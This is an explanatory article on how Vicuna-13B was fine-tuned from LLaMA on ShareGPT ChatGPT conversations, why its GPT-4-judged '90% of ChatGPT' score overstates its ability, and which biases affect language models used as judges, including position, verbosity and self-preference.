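# Vicuna, the ShareGPT conversations and the claim of "90% of ChatGPT" quality

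## The ShareGPT conversations and how Vicuna was trained on them

Vicuna-13B is a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. LMSYS, a group of students and professors from the University of California, Berkeley and several other universities, released it on 30 March 2023. The group made it by training Meta's language model LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. In its announcement, the Vicuna Team (2023) said training cost around $300 and reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, another OpenAI model. In a footnote, the team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

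### Base models and imitation models

LLaMA is a base model, which means that Meta trained it only to continue text. Its training data contained about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and training the 13B version took 135,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor). Such a model contains a good deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a later paper from the same group. They asked LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA produced three variations on the phrase "increasing the money supply". Vicuna produced a numbered list with a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment, much as ChatGPT would.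 GPT-4, as the judge, called Vicuna's answer accurate, although it wrongly said that the purchases push mortgage rates up, when bond-buying normally pushes them down.

The two models differ by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. People can write these examples by hand, but that is slow and expensive. Earlier in March 2023, a group at Stanford had tried a cheaper method with a model they named Alpaca. They used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, then fine-tuned LLaMA on the result. According to the Vicuna Team, the data cost $500, and training the smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, cost another $100. A model trained this way on the outputs of another, usually proprietary, model is called an imitation model.

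Each Alpaca example consisted of one instruction and one answer. The ShareGPT conversations were closer to how people used chatbots, and ChatGPT users had already written the questions.

### What ShareGPT held

Two developers, Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston, launched ShareGPT in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. People were then sharing ChatGPT's answers as screenshots. ShareGPT was a Chrome extension, with a matching shortcut for Safari on iPhones, that added a share button under the conversation. Clicking it published the conversation as a public web page with its own link. Voicebot.ai's *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022) reported more than 4,500 uses in the first few days. The most popular pages then included a request to explain the meaning of life in five paragraphs and a Harry Potter text game with multiple-choice options.

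The slogan invited users to share their "wildest" conversations, so the site was almost certainly not a random sample of what people asked ChatGPT. Users posted what they thought worth showing to others, which probably improved the quality of the data, because people have less reason to publish a dull or useless reply. It also made the collection an unreliable record of ordinary use.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, keeps a copy of ShareGPT's documentation, which describes what a post contained. The extension read the ChatGPT page from top to bottom and stored each message with a label, "human" or "gpt". It kept the user's words as plain text and ChatGPT's replies as HTML, the code that gives a web page its headings, lists and boxes of program code. It also stored a thumbnail of the user's profile picture. The site added a title (the user's first prompt), the time of posting,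 and counts of views, saves and comments.

Visitors could browse examples on an Explore page, and programs could read the database through a public software interface (API). A program could request a list of posts, fifty at a time, sorted by newest or most viewed. Each entry included the identifier that completed the link to the full conversation. At that rate, 1,400 requests would list 70,000 conversations. The Vicuna Team gathered its data with these public interfaces. ShareGPT's developers later switched off the listing function "due to excess traffic". According to a newer copy of the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, API access has ended permanently and, as of 2024, the developers no longer actively maintain the project.

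It is much less clear what ShareGPT's users had agreed to. In a June 2023 version of the extension's Chrome Web Store listing, Eccleston declares that it does not transfer users' data for purposes unrelated to its core function, which the listing describes as sharing links "with your friends". The listing does not mention training language models, though it refers to a separate privacy policy. The declaration covers the developer's own conduct and could not bind a stranger who copied pages that users had made public. Users therefore knew that others could read their conversations, but the listing gives no sign that they had consented to anything more.

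LMSYS published its training code and the model's weights (the trained parameters) but not the conversations. LMSYS said in its announcement that there was "no plan to release the dataset". The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such models are, quotes a firmer statement from the later documentation: "We will not release the ShareGPT dataset". Outsiders therefore cannot check exactly what Vicuna was trained on or repeat the training on the same data.

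Researchers can get fairly close to Vicuna's training data because other people collected conversations from the same site. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes a set of 52,000 conversations that later grew to 90,000. The card attributes the scraping to an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, so the set's provenance is unclear. It also warns of canned responses and leftover HTML, and says the set should hold little personal information because ChatGPT tells users not to enter any. That is a weak assurance, since nobody had checked the data to see whether users followed the advice.

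### The training, step by step

The Vicuna Team first converted the HTML of ChatGPT's replies back into markdown, which marks bold type with asterisks and headings with number signs. A model trained on the HTML would learn to write layout code too. In the sample record on the dataset card, for example, ChatGPT's answer to a question about the SAS programming language begins with a string of layout code before the first word, "Yes".

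Next, the team filtered out "some inappropriate or low-quality samples". The announcement does not give the criteria or the number of conversations removed.

The team then split long conversations into segments that fitted the model's maximum context length. A segment from the middle of a conversation lacks the earlier messages, so a reply in it may refer to something that the segment does not include.

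The main change to Alpaca's recipe concerned the loss, the number that training tries to make small. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is large when the token that actually follows had a low probability. A base model learns from every token in this way. The Vicuna Team counted only the tokens that the chatbot had written. If x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a conversation and A is the set of positions that belong to the chatbot's replies, the loss in its usual form is

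L = −(1/|A|) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with the sum taken over the positions t in A.

In an invented conversation, a user asks "What is the capital of Peru?" and the chatbot replies "Lima". The user then asks "How high is it?" and the chatbot replies "About 150 metres above sea level". If every word is one token and punctuation is ignored, the conversation has seventeen tokens, but only the chatbot's seven count towards the sum. If the model gave "Lima" a probability of one half, that word adds log 2, or about 0.69. The user's ten words add nothing, so the model isn't trained to produce the user's questions. When it predicts a reply, though, it uses the user's words that come before it as context. For the second reply, the context also includes "Lima", which is what "it" refers to. Training on such conversations teaches a model to handle follow-up questions, which Alpaca's single-turn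 data did not contain.

The loss measures how well the model predicts what ChatGPT wrote, whether or not it is true, and applies in the same way to the facts in a reply and to its style. If ChatGPT had given the wrong height, training would have pushed Vicuna towards that wrong height just as strongly.

To handle longer conversations, the team also raised the maximum context, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. This greatly increased the memory needed for training. The team reduced it with two known techniques: gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results when needed instead of storing them all, and flash attention, which avoids storing a full table of the relations between every pair of tokens.

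Training took one day on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors of the time. That is 192 GPU-hours, about one seven-hundredth of what Meta had used to train LLaMA-13B. The team rented spot instances, spare cloud machines that a provider rents out cheaply but can take back at any time, and used a program called SkyPilot to resume training elsewhere after an interruption. The team estimated that this cut the cost of training the 13B model from around $1,000 to $300, and of a 7B version from $500 to about $140.

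The $300 cost is real, but it covers only the final stage of training and leaves out Meta's work on LLaMA. It also includes nothing for data, because LMSYS collected the ShareGPT conversations free of charge. Users had produced those conversations in the ordinary course of using ChatGPT, whereas Alpaca's makers had paid OpenAI for their examples.

### Later versions

Vicuna went through several versions, and descriptions of it often mix them up. The model announced in March 2023, which the 90% figure refers to, was trained on about 70,000 conversations. The paper by Zheng and colleagues describes a later model, for which LMSYS had 125,000 conversations after cleaning. LMSYS split these into 257,000 training sequences containing 370 million tokens. Training took three passes through the data (epochs) in batches of 128 sequences, or roughly 6,000 updates to the model's parameters. The learning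 rate, which sets the size of each update, was 2e-5 (0.00002). The longest run took around two days, again on eight A100s.

The paper also reports that Alpaca's dataset had only 4.4 million tokens, less than an eightieth of the later Vicuna set. The numbers of examples were much closer, at 52,000 for Alpaca and 70,000 or 125,000 for Vicuna. The announcement had already described the March dataset as 40 times larger than Alpaca's, which must refer to the amount of text and implies roughly 180 million tokens.

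Much of the difference is in the length of the answers. The average reply is 373 tokens in the later Vicuna data and 65 in Alpaca's. A model trained on long replies tends to write long replies, and the Vicuna Team found its model's answers "more detailed and well-structured" than Alpaca's. Some of this helps the user, but the difference in length also makes any comparison between the two models hard to interpret if the judge prefers longer answers.

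In August 2023 LMSYS moved Vicuna to a new base model. Version 1.5 started from Llama 2, Meta's successor to LLaMA, and used around 125,000 ShareGPT conversations, according to *vicuna 7b v1.5*, LMSYS's published description of one of the version 1.5 models. Because version 1.5 had a different base model and more training data, its results are poor evidence about the chatbot of March 2023.

### The question of permission

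LMSYS offered its demo for non-commercial use only, subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for the data and ShareGPT's privacy practices, and asked readers to report potential violations. OpenAI's terms are the difficult part. The 14 March version of OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) forbade customers to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". A separate clause forbade them to extract output by scraping or other automated means, except through OpenAI's own API. But users kept ownership of their input and received OpenAI's rights in the output, which they could use for any purpose, including publication, if they complied with the terms. Users therefore appear to have been free to publish their conversations.

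Whether LMSYS was free to train on the conversations depends on whether OpenAI's restriction applies to people who get the text from someone else. According to the dataset card on Hugging Face, it does not, because a person who downloads a file is not using OpenAI's service. Hartford similarly argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the output belongs to the user, who can release it under an open licence, free of OpenAI's restrictions.

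This seems right for someone who never accepted the terms. The argument is weaker for LMSYS, whose members used ChatGPT and GPT-4 in their own evaluation and so had presumably accepted them. The clause covers "output from the Services" and is not limited to output the customer requested. On a strict reading, a customer who trains a competing model on a stranger's conversation is also in breach. But the terms do not define "compete", and it is at least doubtful that a non-commercial research model does so, so the wording alone does not settle whether LMSYS breached them.

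If users own their conversations, their consent should carry more weight, but neither LMSYS's announcement nor the extension's listing records any consent to training. The dataset card waives all rights in the collection, partly on the ground that nobody can hold copyright in machine output. That reasoning may apply to ChatGPT's replies, but it doesn't cover the prompts, which people wrote.

Google, like LMSYS, faced questions about ShareGPT. In the same week, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the AI researcher Jacob Devlin had left Google after warning its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other senior managers about the training of Google's chatbot Bard. Devlin believed that the Bard team "appeared to be relying heavily" on ShareGPT, according to the passage quoted in 9to5Google's *Bard reportedly used responses from ChatGPT for training, Google denies*. Some of his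 colleagues reportedly thought that this broke OpenAI's terms. Devlin joined OpenAI, and Google stopped using the data, according to the same report.

Google denied the story. Its spokesman Chris Pappas told The Verge that "Bard is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT," as Android Authority's *Google accused of ripping off OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023) reported on the day of Vicuna's release. Because the denial is in the present tense, it could still be true if the team had used such data and then stopped. According to BGR, when The Verge asked whether Google had ever used such data, Pappas would only refer to the earlier statement. The public evidence for the allegation is thus one news report of what a departing employee believed.

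Later disputes over distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, have involved companies accused of using their own accounts to collect those outputs at scale. These cases are simpler under terms like OpenAI's, because whoever opens an account accepts the terms. The bans on competing models and automated extraction therefore apply directly to the company, with no third party involved. A company with its own accounts can also choose questions that draw out the abilities it wants to copy, whereas LMSYS was limited to the conversations that ShareGPT's users had posted.

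## How GPT-4's scores became "90% of ChatGPT"

### The questions and the scoring

The Vicuna benchmark has 80 questions, and GPT-4 helped write them and scored the answers. The Vicuna Team chose eight categories, prompted GPT-4 for questions that weaker models would struggle with, and kept ten per category.

Very few of the questions in the published file have an answer that a judge could check. One of the eight categories combined coding and mathematics, with seven coding tasks and three mathematics problems. The mathematics problems are to find the value of 5x³ − 2x + 3 when x is 2, solve 3x + 10 = 5(x − 2), and find the length of the line from (2, −2) to (10, 4). Most of the other 70 questions are open-ended, such as how to manage time better, how a pirate captain would motivate his crew, or what would have happened if the Aztecs had repelled the Spanish. Ten of the 70 call for estimates,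 such as the number of snowflakes in a typical winter, where a plausible line of reasoning matters more than the final number.

Five chatbots answered the questions: LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B, Google's Bard, ChatGPT and Vicuna. GPT-4 then received one question at a time with two answers, Vicuna's and a rival's. *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra et al., 2023), a Microsoft paper on another LLaMA-based chatbot, reprints the prompt. GPT-4 had to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and give each answer one overall score from 1 to 10. It had to write the two scores on the first line and explain them afterwards. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the explanation could not influence the scores. Detail also counted as a merit in itself, which suited Vicuna because it was trained on long replies.

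The team added up the 80 scores on each side, so the highest possible total was 800.

| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total ÷ opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The "90%*" in the announcement's title comes from the last row, where Vicuna's total of 638 divided by ChatGPT's 693 is 0.92. ChatGPT averaged 8.7 per question and Vicuna 8.0.

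### Why 92% is not a share of ability

Vicuna's total varies from 638 to 704 depending on its opponent. The team seems to have collected one set of answers from each chatbot. If so, GPT-4 gave the same Vicuna answers an average of 8.0 when they were paired with ChatGPT's and 8.8 when they were paired with Alpaca's. GPT-4 evidently scored each answer partly by comparison with the one beside it. This 66-point difference is larger than the 55 points that separated Vicuna from ChatGPT.

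The scale also starts high. LLaMA never met ChatGPT directly in this test, but chaining two of the ratios gives a rough estimate:

LLaMA / ChatGPT ≈ (513 / 694) × (638 / 693) ≈ 0.74 × 0.92 ≈ 0.68

The estimate assumes that ratios carry over from one pairing to another, which is doubtful because the totals shift. By this estimate, untuned LLaMA-13B, which often fails to answer the question, scores about 68% of ChatGPT's total, and Alpaca scores 76%. Vicuna's fine-tuning therefore added about 24 percentage points on this scale. The scale also leaves little room above ChatGPT, since a perfect 800 would be only 115% of ChatGPT's total.

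A ratio is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero, as length and weight do. The zero of GPT-4's scale is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, on which twenty degrees is not twice as hot as ten. Subtracting five points from every score doesn't change which of two answers GPT-4 rated higher, but it lowers Vicuna's average to 2.98 and ChatGPT's to 3.66, so the ratio falls from 92% to 81%.

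The announcement also reported that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, or 36 of 80. ChatGPT won the other 44. This is compatible with the 92% figure, which also reflects the size of the margins. A chatbot that scored 8 on every question against a rival's 9 would reach 89% of the rival's total without winning once. The 45% is easier to interpret, but it counts ties with wins and still depends on GPT-4's judgement.

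The Vicuna Team was open about much of this. The footnote called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and said further rigorous evaluation was needed, and the main text said the method was not yet "rigorous or mature". The team had noticed that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks", and it listed reasoning and mathematics among Vicuna's own weaknesses. Yet the same announcement described Vicuna's answers as having "quality on par with ChatGPT", without a footnote. The team's own results don't support that phrase, since ChatGPT had the higher total and won more than half of the questions.

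LMSYS later advised against using the test. The notes to its archived evaluation code, *vicuna-blog-eval* (2023), give two reasons: the questions are "relatively easy", and the method doesn't correct for position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears.

### How the figure travelled

*Collaboration releases Vicuna*, a press release from MBZUAI, one of the universities involved, restated the figure as "90% of the subjective quality of ChatGPT". It also argued that Vicuna undermined the "orthodoxy" that models with more parameters give better results, but a test of eighty mostly open-ended questions is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

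The best-known document to draw on Vicuna was a leaked Google memo, published on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over freely available models. He linked to the Vicuna announcement but did not repeat the 90% figure. In a timeline entry that misdates the release to 19 March, he credited a 13B model with "parity" (his quotation marks) with Bard and called the evaluation method "suspect". Although he distrusted the test, he wrote elsewhere that the best of the small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", which is close to the most flattering reading of the test's result.

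Later the same month, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) presented a way of fine-tuning large models with much less memory and used it to make a family of chatbots called Guanaco. The largest, with 65 billion parameters, took 24 hours to train on a single graphics processor and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark. Guanaco is not an imitation model, because the rules for collecting its training conversations forbade the use of GPT models.

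The paper gives good reasons not to rely on the 99.3% score. Its 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 4.4 points, which overlaps with the interval for Vicuna's score, 94.9% plus or minus 4.5. (Vicuna's row in the results table is identical to that of another chatbot, Open Assistant, so one of the two may be a copying error.) Dettmers and colleagues suspected that the intervals were wide because it is unclear whether 8 out of 10 means the same thing for different kinds of question. In the abstract, where they report the 99.3%, they also warn that current chatbot benchmarks "are not trustworthy".

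They fine-tuned the same 65B LLaMA model on different datasets and tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The untuned model scored 63.4%, Guanaco scored 62.2%, and a version trained on FLAN v2, a large collection of language tasks, scored 63.9%. On the Vicuna benchmark, Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score and the FLAN version reached 48.4%, even though their MMLU scores were nearly the same.

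How Vicuna compared with ChatGPT also depended on the questions. Dettmers and colleagues had GPT-4 pick winners between pairs of answers and turned the results into Elo ratings, whose differences predict how often one side wins. Vicuna was slightly ahead of ChatGPT on the 80 Vicuna questions, at 974 to 966, but trailed by 936 to 1,015 on 953 questions from the Open Assistant dataset. The second gap predicts that Vicuna would win about 39% of the time.

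The number was sometimes cited without these qualifications. A survey published more than two years later, *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), cites the 99.3% as a "testament to QLoRA's efficiency" with no confidence interval beside it.

By July 2023 OpenChat, a project that fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 6,000 GPT-4 conversations from ShareGPT, had reported 105.7% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna benchmark. Its later results do not show a clear lead over ChatGPT, though a model trained on GPT-4's answers could in principle overtake it. On MT-Bench, LMSYS's harder replacement for the Vicuna questions, OpenChat reported scores of 7.01 out of 10 for its version 3.2 and 7.94 for ChatGPT, although the two were about even when compared head to head.

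### The same model on harder questions

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the Vicuna test while evaluating Orca, their own 13B chatbot, and also found that Vicuna scored 92% as high as ChatGPT. They then used four other sets of questions. Two were open-ended, and GPT-4 again judged the answers. The other two, AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard, had multiple-choice questions with known answers. AGIEval draws on exams such as the SAT and the American law school admission test, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

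| Test | Vicuna-13B as % of ChatGPT | Orca-13B as % of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna benchmark (80 prompts) | 92 | 101.5 |
| Awesome Prompts (164 prompts) | 86.5 | 98.1 |
| WizardLM prompts (218 prompts) | 77.1 | 84.9 |
| AGIEval | 62 | 88 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 48 | slightly over 100 |

The exam percentages are also ratios. On AGIEval, Vicuna answered 29.3% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 47.2%, which gives 62%. Guessing raises this ratio, because it earns both models some marks on a multiple-choice test. The ratios may also be too low, because the scoring program accepted only the first capital letter of a reply as the answer, which may have penalised wordy replies, and ChatGPT's training data may have included some BIG-Bench questions. These two problems are unlikely to explain the whole fall from 92% to 62% and 48%.

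### What imitation copied in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, looked for the cause of such gaps. They trained models similar to Vicuna, based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and the older GPT-2, but did not test Vicuna itself. Their main dataset contained about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

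In a blind test, about 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT slightly more. The researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably review them, so this test, like the Vicuna benchmark, consisted largely of questions on which a fluent answer is hard to fault.

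The results were very different on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge that checks for an exact match with a known answer. LLaMA-13B scored 20 before training on the broad ChatGPT data and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. More imitation data brought little or no improvement on this or the other benchmarks, but using a larger base model improved scores.

The models' resemblance to ChatGPT's style did improve steadily. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most data, 150 million tokens, did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model explain how one family of machine-learning algorithms improves on another. Both answers open with an overview,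 list the differences and close with a summary, but ChatGPT's is mostly correct and the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

This explains how Vicuna could do so well in March 2023. Layout and tone recur in every conversation, but a given fact may appear once or never, so training that treated style and facts alike taught Vicuna the style better. A judge who does not check the facts will therefore find its answers similar to ChatGPT's.

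The drop from 20 to 15 is weaker evidence than it looks. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training data conflicted with the benchmarks. A chatty reply can contain the right name and still fail an exact match, so some of the drop may reflect how the model phrased its answers rather than what it knew. The same doubt applies to their most encouraging result, a rise to 27 after they trained the 13B model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT. They took this as evidence that imitating one narrow skill is far easier than imitating ChatGPT as a whole. That is plausible, but the training also taught the model to answer in a few words, and short answers score better on this test.

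They argued that matching ChatGPT broadly by imitation would take enormous datasets of much greater variety and quality. Mukherjee and colleagues set out to meet those conditions by training Orca on 5 million ChatGPT responses and 1 million from GPT-4, many of them with step-by-step explanations. Like Vicuna, Orca started from LLaMA-13B. It scored 41.7% on the AGIEval exams, against Vicuna's 29.3%. Imitation data could therefore improve performance on questions with right answers, though Orca had far more of it than Vicuna, and of a different kind.

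### Later evidence from reasoning models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller models on R1's output, using 800,000 curated examples according to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025). One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 79.8% for R1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company also reports that this fine-tuning worked significantly better than applying its large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) directly to a base model of the same size.

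*DeepDistill* (2025) narrowed the gap further with a 72B model trained only by supervised fine-tuning, as Vicuna was. The model scored 79.2% on the same competition, almost level with R1. It was further behind on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with 65.7% to R1's 71.5%.

Competition problems have definite answers, so a confident tone doesn't improve a model's score. These results therefore rule out the broad claim that imitation can transfer only style, but they do not show that Vicuna's training transferred ChatGPT's abilities. The DeepSeek data contained large amounts of worked reasoning concentrated on particular skills, while Mukherjee and colleagues observed that ShareGPT's users had mostly posted creative writing and requests for information. The reasoning models are closer to the narrow imitation that succeeded in the 2023 study.

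The base model still limits what imitation can achieve. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) examined models fine-tuned on only 1,000 questions with reasoning included. When a 1.5B-parameter model was trained on DeepSeek's long chains of reasoning, over 60% of its wrong answers came from repeating itself. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared two base models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family after the same number of training steps. On a number theory problem, the 1.7B model found the right candidates early but then looped without settling on an answer. The researchers concluded that it was imitating the form of careful reasoning, whereas the 14B model had learned to reason. That interpretation rests on a few sample answers, but it agrees with Gudibande and colleagues, who found in 2023 that a better base model helped more than additional imitation data.

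## Biases of a language model used as a judge

### Position bias

Two months after Vicuna's release, *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) reran the comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT on the same 80 questions. It used LMSYS's original prompt, which told GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement, and ran every comparison in both orders. Vicuna won 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. GPT-4's verdict changed with the order on 37 of the 80 questions. When ChatGPT judged the same answers, it favoured whichever came second and changed its verdict on 66 questions.

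The order of the answers affected GPT-4's verdicts much less when one chatbot was clearly better. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 92.5% of the questions whether its answer came first or second, and only four verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Order had a strong effect when GPT-4's two scores were within a point of each other and little effect when they were three or more points apart. In LMSYS's test, Vicuna and ChatGPT were 0.7 points apart on average, so order could easily have decided many of the verdicts.

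GPT-4's bias toward the first answer could have raised or lowered the 92% figure, depending on whose answer LMSYS showed first. The results suggest that ChatGPT's came first, which would have put Vicuna at a disadvantage. LMSYS reported that Vicuna won or tied on 36 questions. In the rerun, Vicuna won 41 outright when its answer came first and 19 when it came second, so the original result looks more like a test in which Vicuna came second. This is weak evidence, since the rerun may have used a different version of GPT-4.

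In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues had models judge pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5 to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict whichever answer came first 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2%, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 23.8%. GPT-4's consistency fell to 51.2% when it had to score both answers, as in the Vicuna benchmark, instead of naming a winner. Verdicts were also more consistent on mathematics and coding questions (86%) than on writing (42%) or humanities questions (36%). The Vicuna benchmark consisted mostly of open-ended questions, where order has the most influence.

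One remedy is to have the judge write its explanation before its scores. LMSYS's prompt had GPT-4 write the scores first, so it could not base them on the explanation. When Wang and colleagues reversed the order, GPT-4's agreement with the majority verdict of three human annotators rose from 52.7% to 56.5%. Averaging the scores from three such evaluations raised it to 58.7%.

Another remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the scores. Suppose an answer gains b points from coming first, and that Vicuna and ChatGPT would otherwise score v and c. Their averages over the two orders are v + b/2 and c + b/2, so the difference between them is still v − c. The bias cancels completely only if both chatbots gain equally from coming first. Agreement with the annotators reached 62.5% with three responses in each order, compared with 60.9% for six responses without the balanced orders,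 so most of the gain came from the explanations and the repetition.

Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule for verdicts without scores. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the result is a tie. This prevents false wins but also discards any real preference the judge had on those questions.

### Verbosity bias

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers that are no better. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the new list before the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded answer better in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 (8.7%).

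GPT-4 could therefore spot blatant repetition, but an answer can also grow through extra examples and qualifications. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this can affect scores on AlpacaEval, a test with 805 instructions. The judge is GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, which compares each model's answers with a fixed set of its own. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Some of the added detail was presumably useful, but the same model wrote both the concise and the detailed answers, so the gap doesn't reflect a difference in ability between models.

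The researchers corrected for length with a statistical model of the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's strength relative to the standard answers, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. γ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ is how strongly difficulty affects this model. After fitting the formula, the researchers set d to zero to remove the length term and averaged the probabilities over all instructions.

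The length correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. One version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places, and the 13B version of Guanaco fell 12. However, the correction can also remove credit for detail that readers would value. The Vicuna benchmark had no such correction and used a prompt instructing GPT-4 to reward detail.

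### Errors on mathematics

Zheng and colleagues also gave GPT-4 ten math questions with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, showing each pair of answers once in each order. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases.

GPT-4 made mistakes as a judge even on problems it could solve. One question asked for the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. GPT-4 gave the correct total when it answered the question alone. When judging a chatbot's answer of $295, it correctly calculated the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but then added them up to $295.

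Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before judging cut the failures to 6 of 20. GPT-4 could still see the chatbots' answers while it worked, and it often copied their mistakes. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate session and was then shown that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 of 20. This method helps only when the judge can solve the problem. The Vicuna benchmark had three mathematics problems, so such errors can have had only a small effect on its totals.

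### Self-preference and preference leakage

Zheng and colleagues concluded in 2023 that they had too little data to tell whether language models favour their own answers when judging. GPT-4's answers had a 10% higher win rate when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and Claude-v1's had a 25% higher win rate when Claude-v1 was the judge. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models.

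Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a fairer test that compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for similarly wrong answers from another model of comparable ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied a broader effect, a judge's preference for models of its own family. They had four families of openly available models judge answers from all four, though no judge saw its own text. To separate bias from quality, they kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The Qwen judge, for example, gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The average difference across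 the four families was 6.7 points. Familiarity may explain part of this preference, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token for token, and the family effect shrank by 61% once the researchers allowed for this.

Labels indicating who wrote an answer can also bias a judge. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task without generated text, so that style could not influence the judges. Self-preference disappeared when nothing indicated whose choices were being scored. It returned when the researchers labelled a choice as the judge's own, even if the label was false. LMSYS's prompt called the chatbots "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", so labels of this kind did not affect Vicuna's score, but a style familiar to the judge could have.

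GPT-4 judged Vicuna, which had learned from another OpenAI model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem, in which a judge favours a model because the judge is related to the model that wrote the favoured model's training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned copies of a small base model on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the fine-tuned copies.

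In one comparison on AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time when GPT-4o was the judge and 36.8% when Gemini was. The average is 45.95%, so the win rate under GPT-4o was 19.9% above it. The same calculation for Gemini and its own student gives 16.9%, and the mean of the two results, 18.4%, is the preference leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini. Averaging this with their score on a second test, Arena-Hard, gives 23.6%. The score for GPT-4o and Llama, however, was close to zero.

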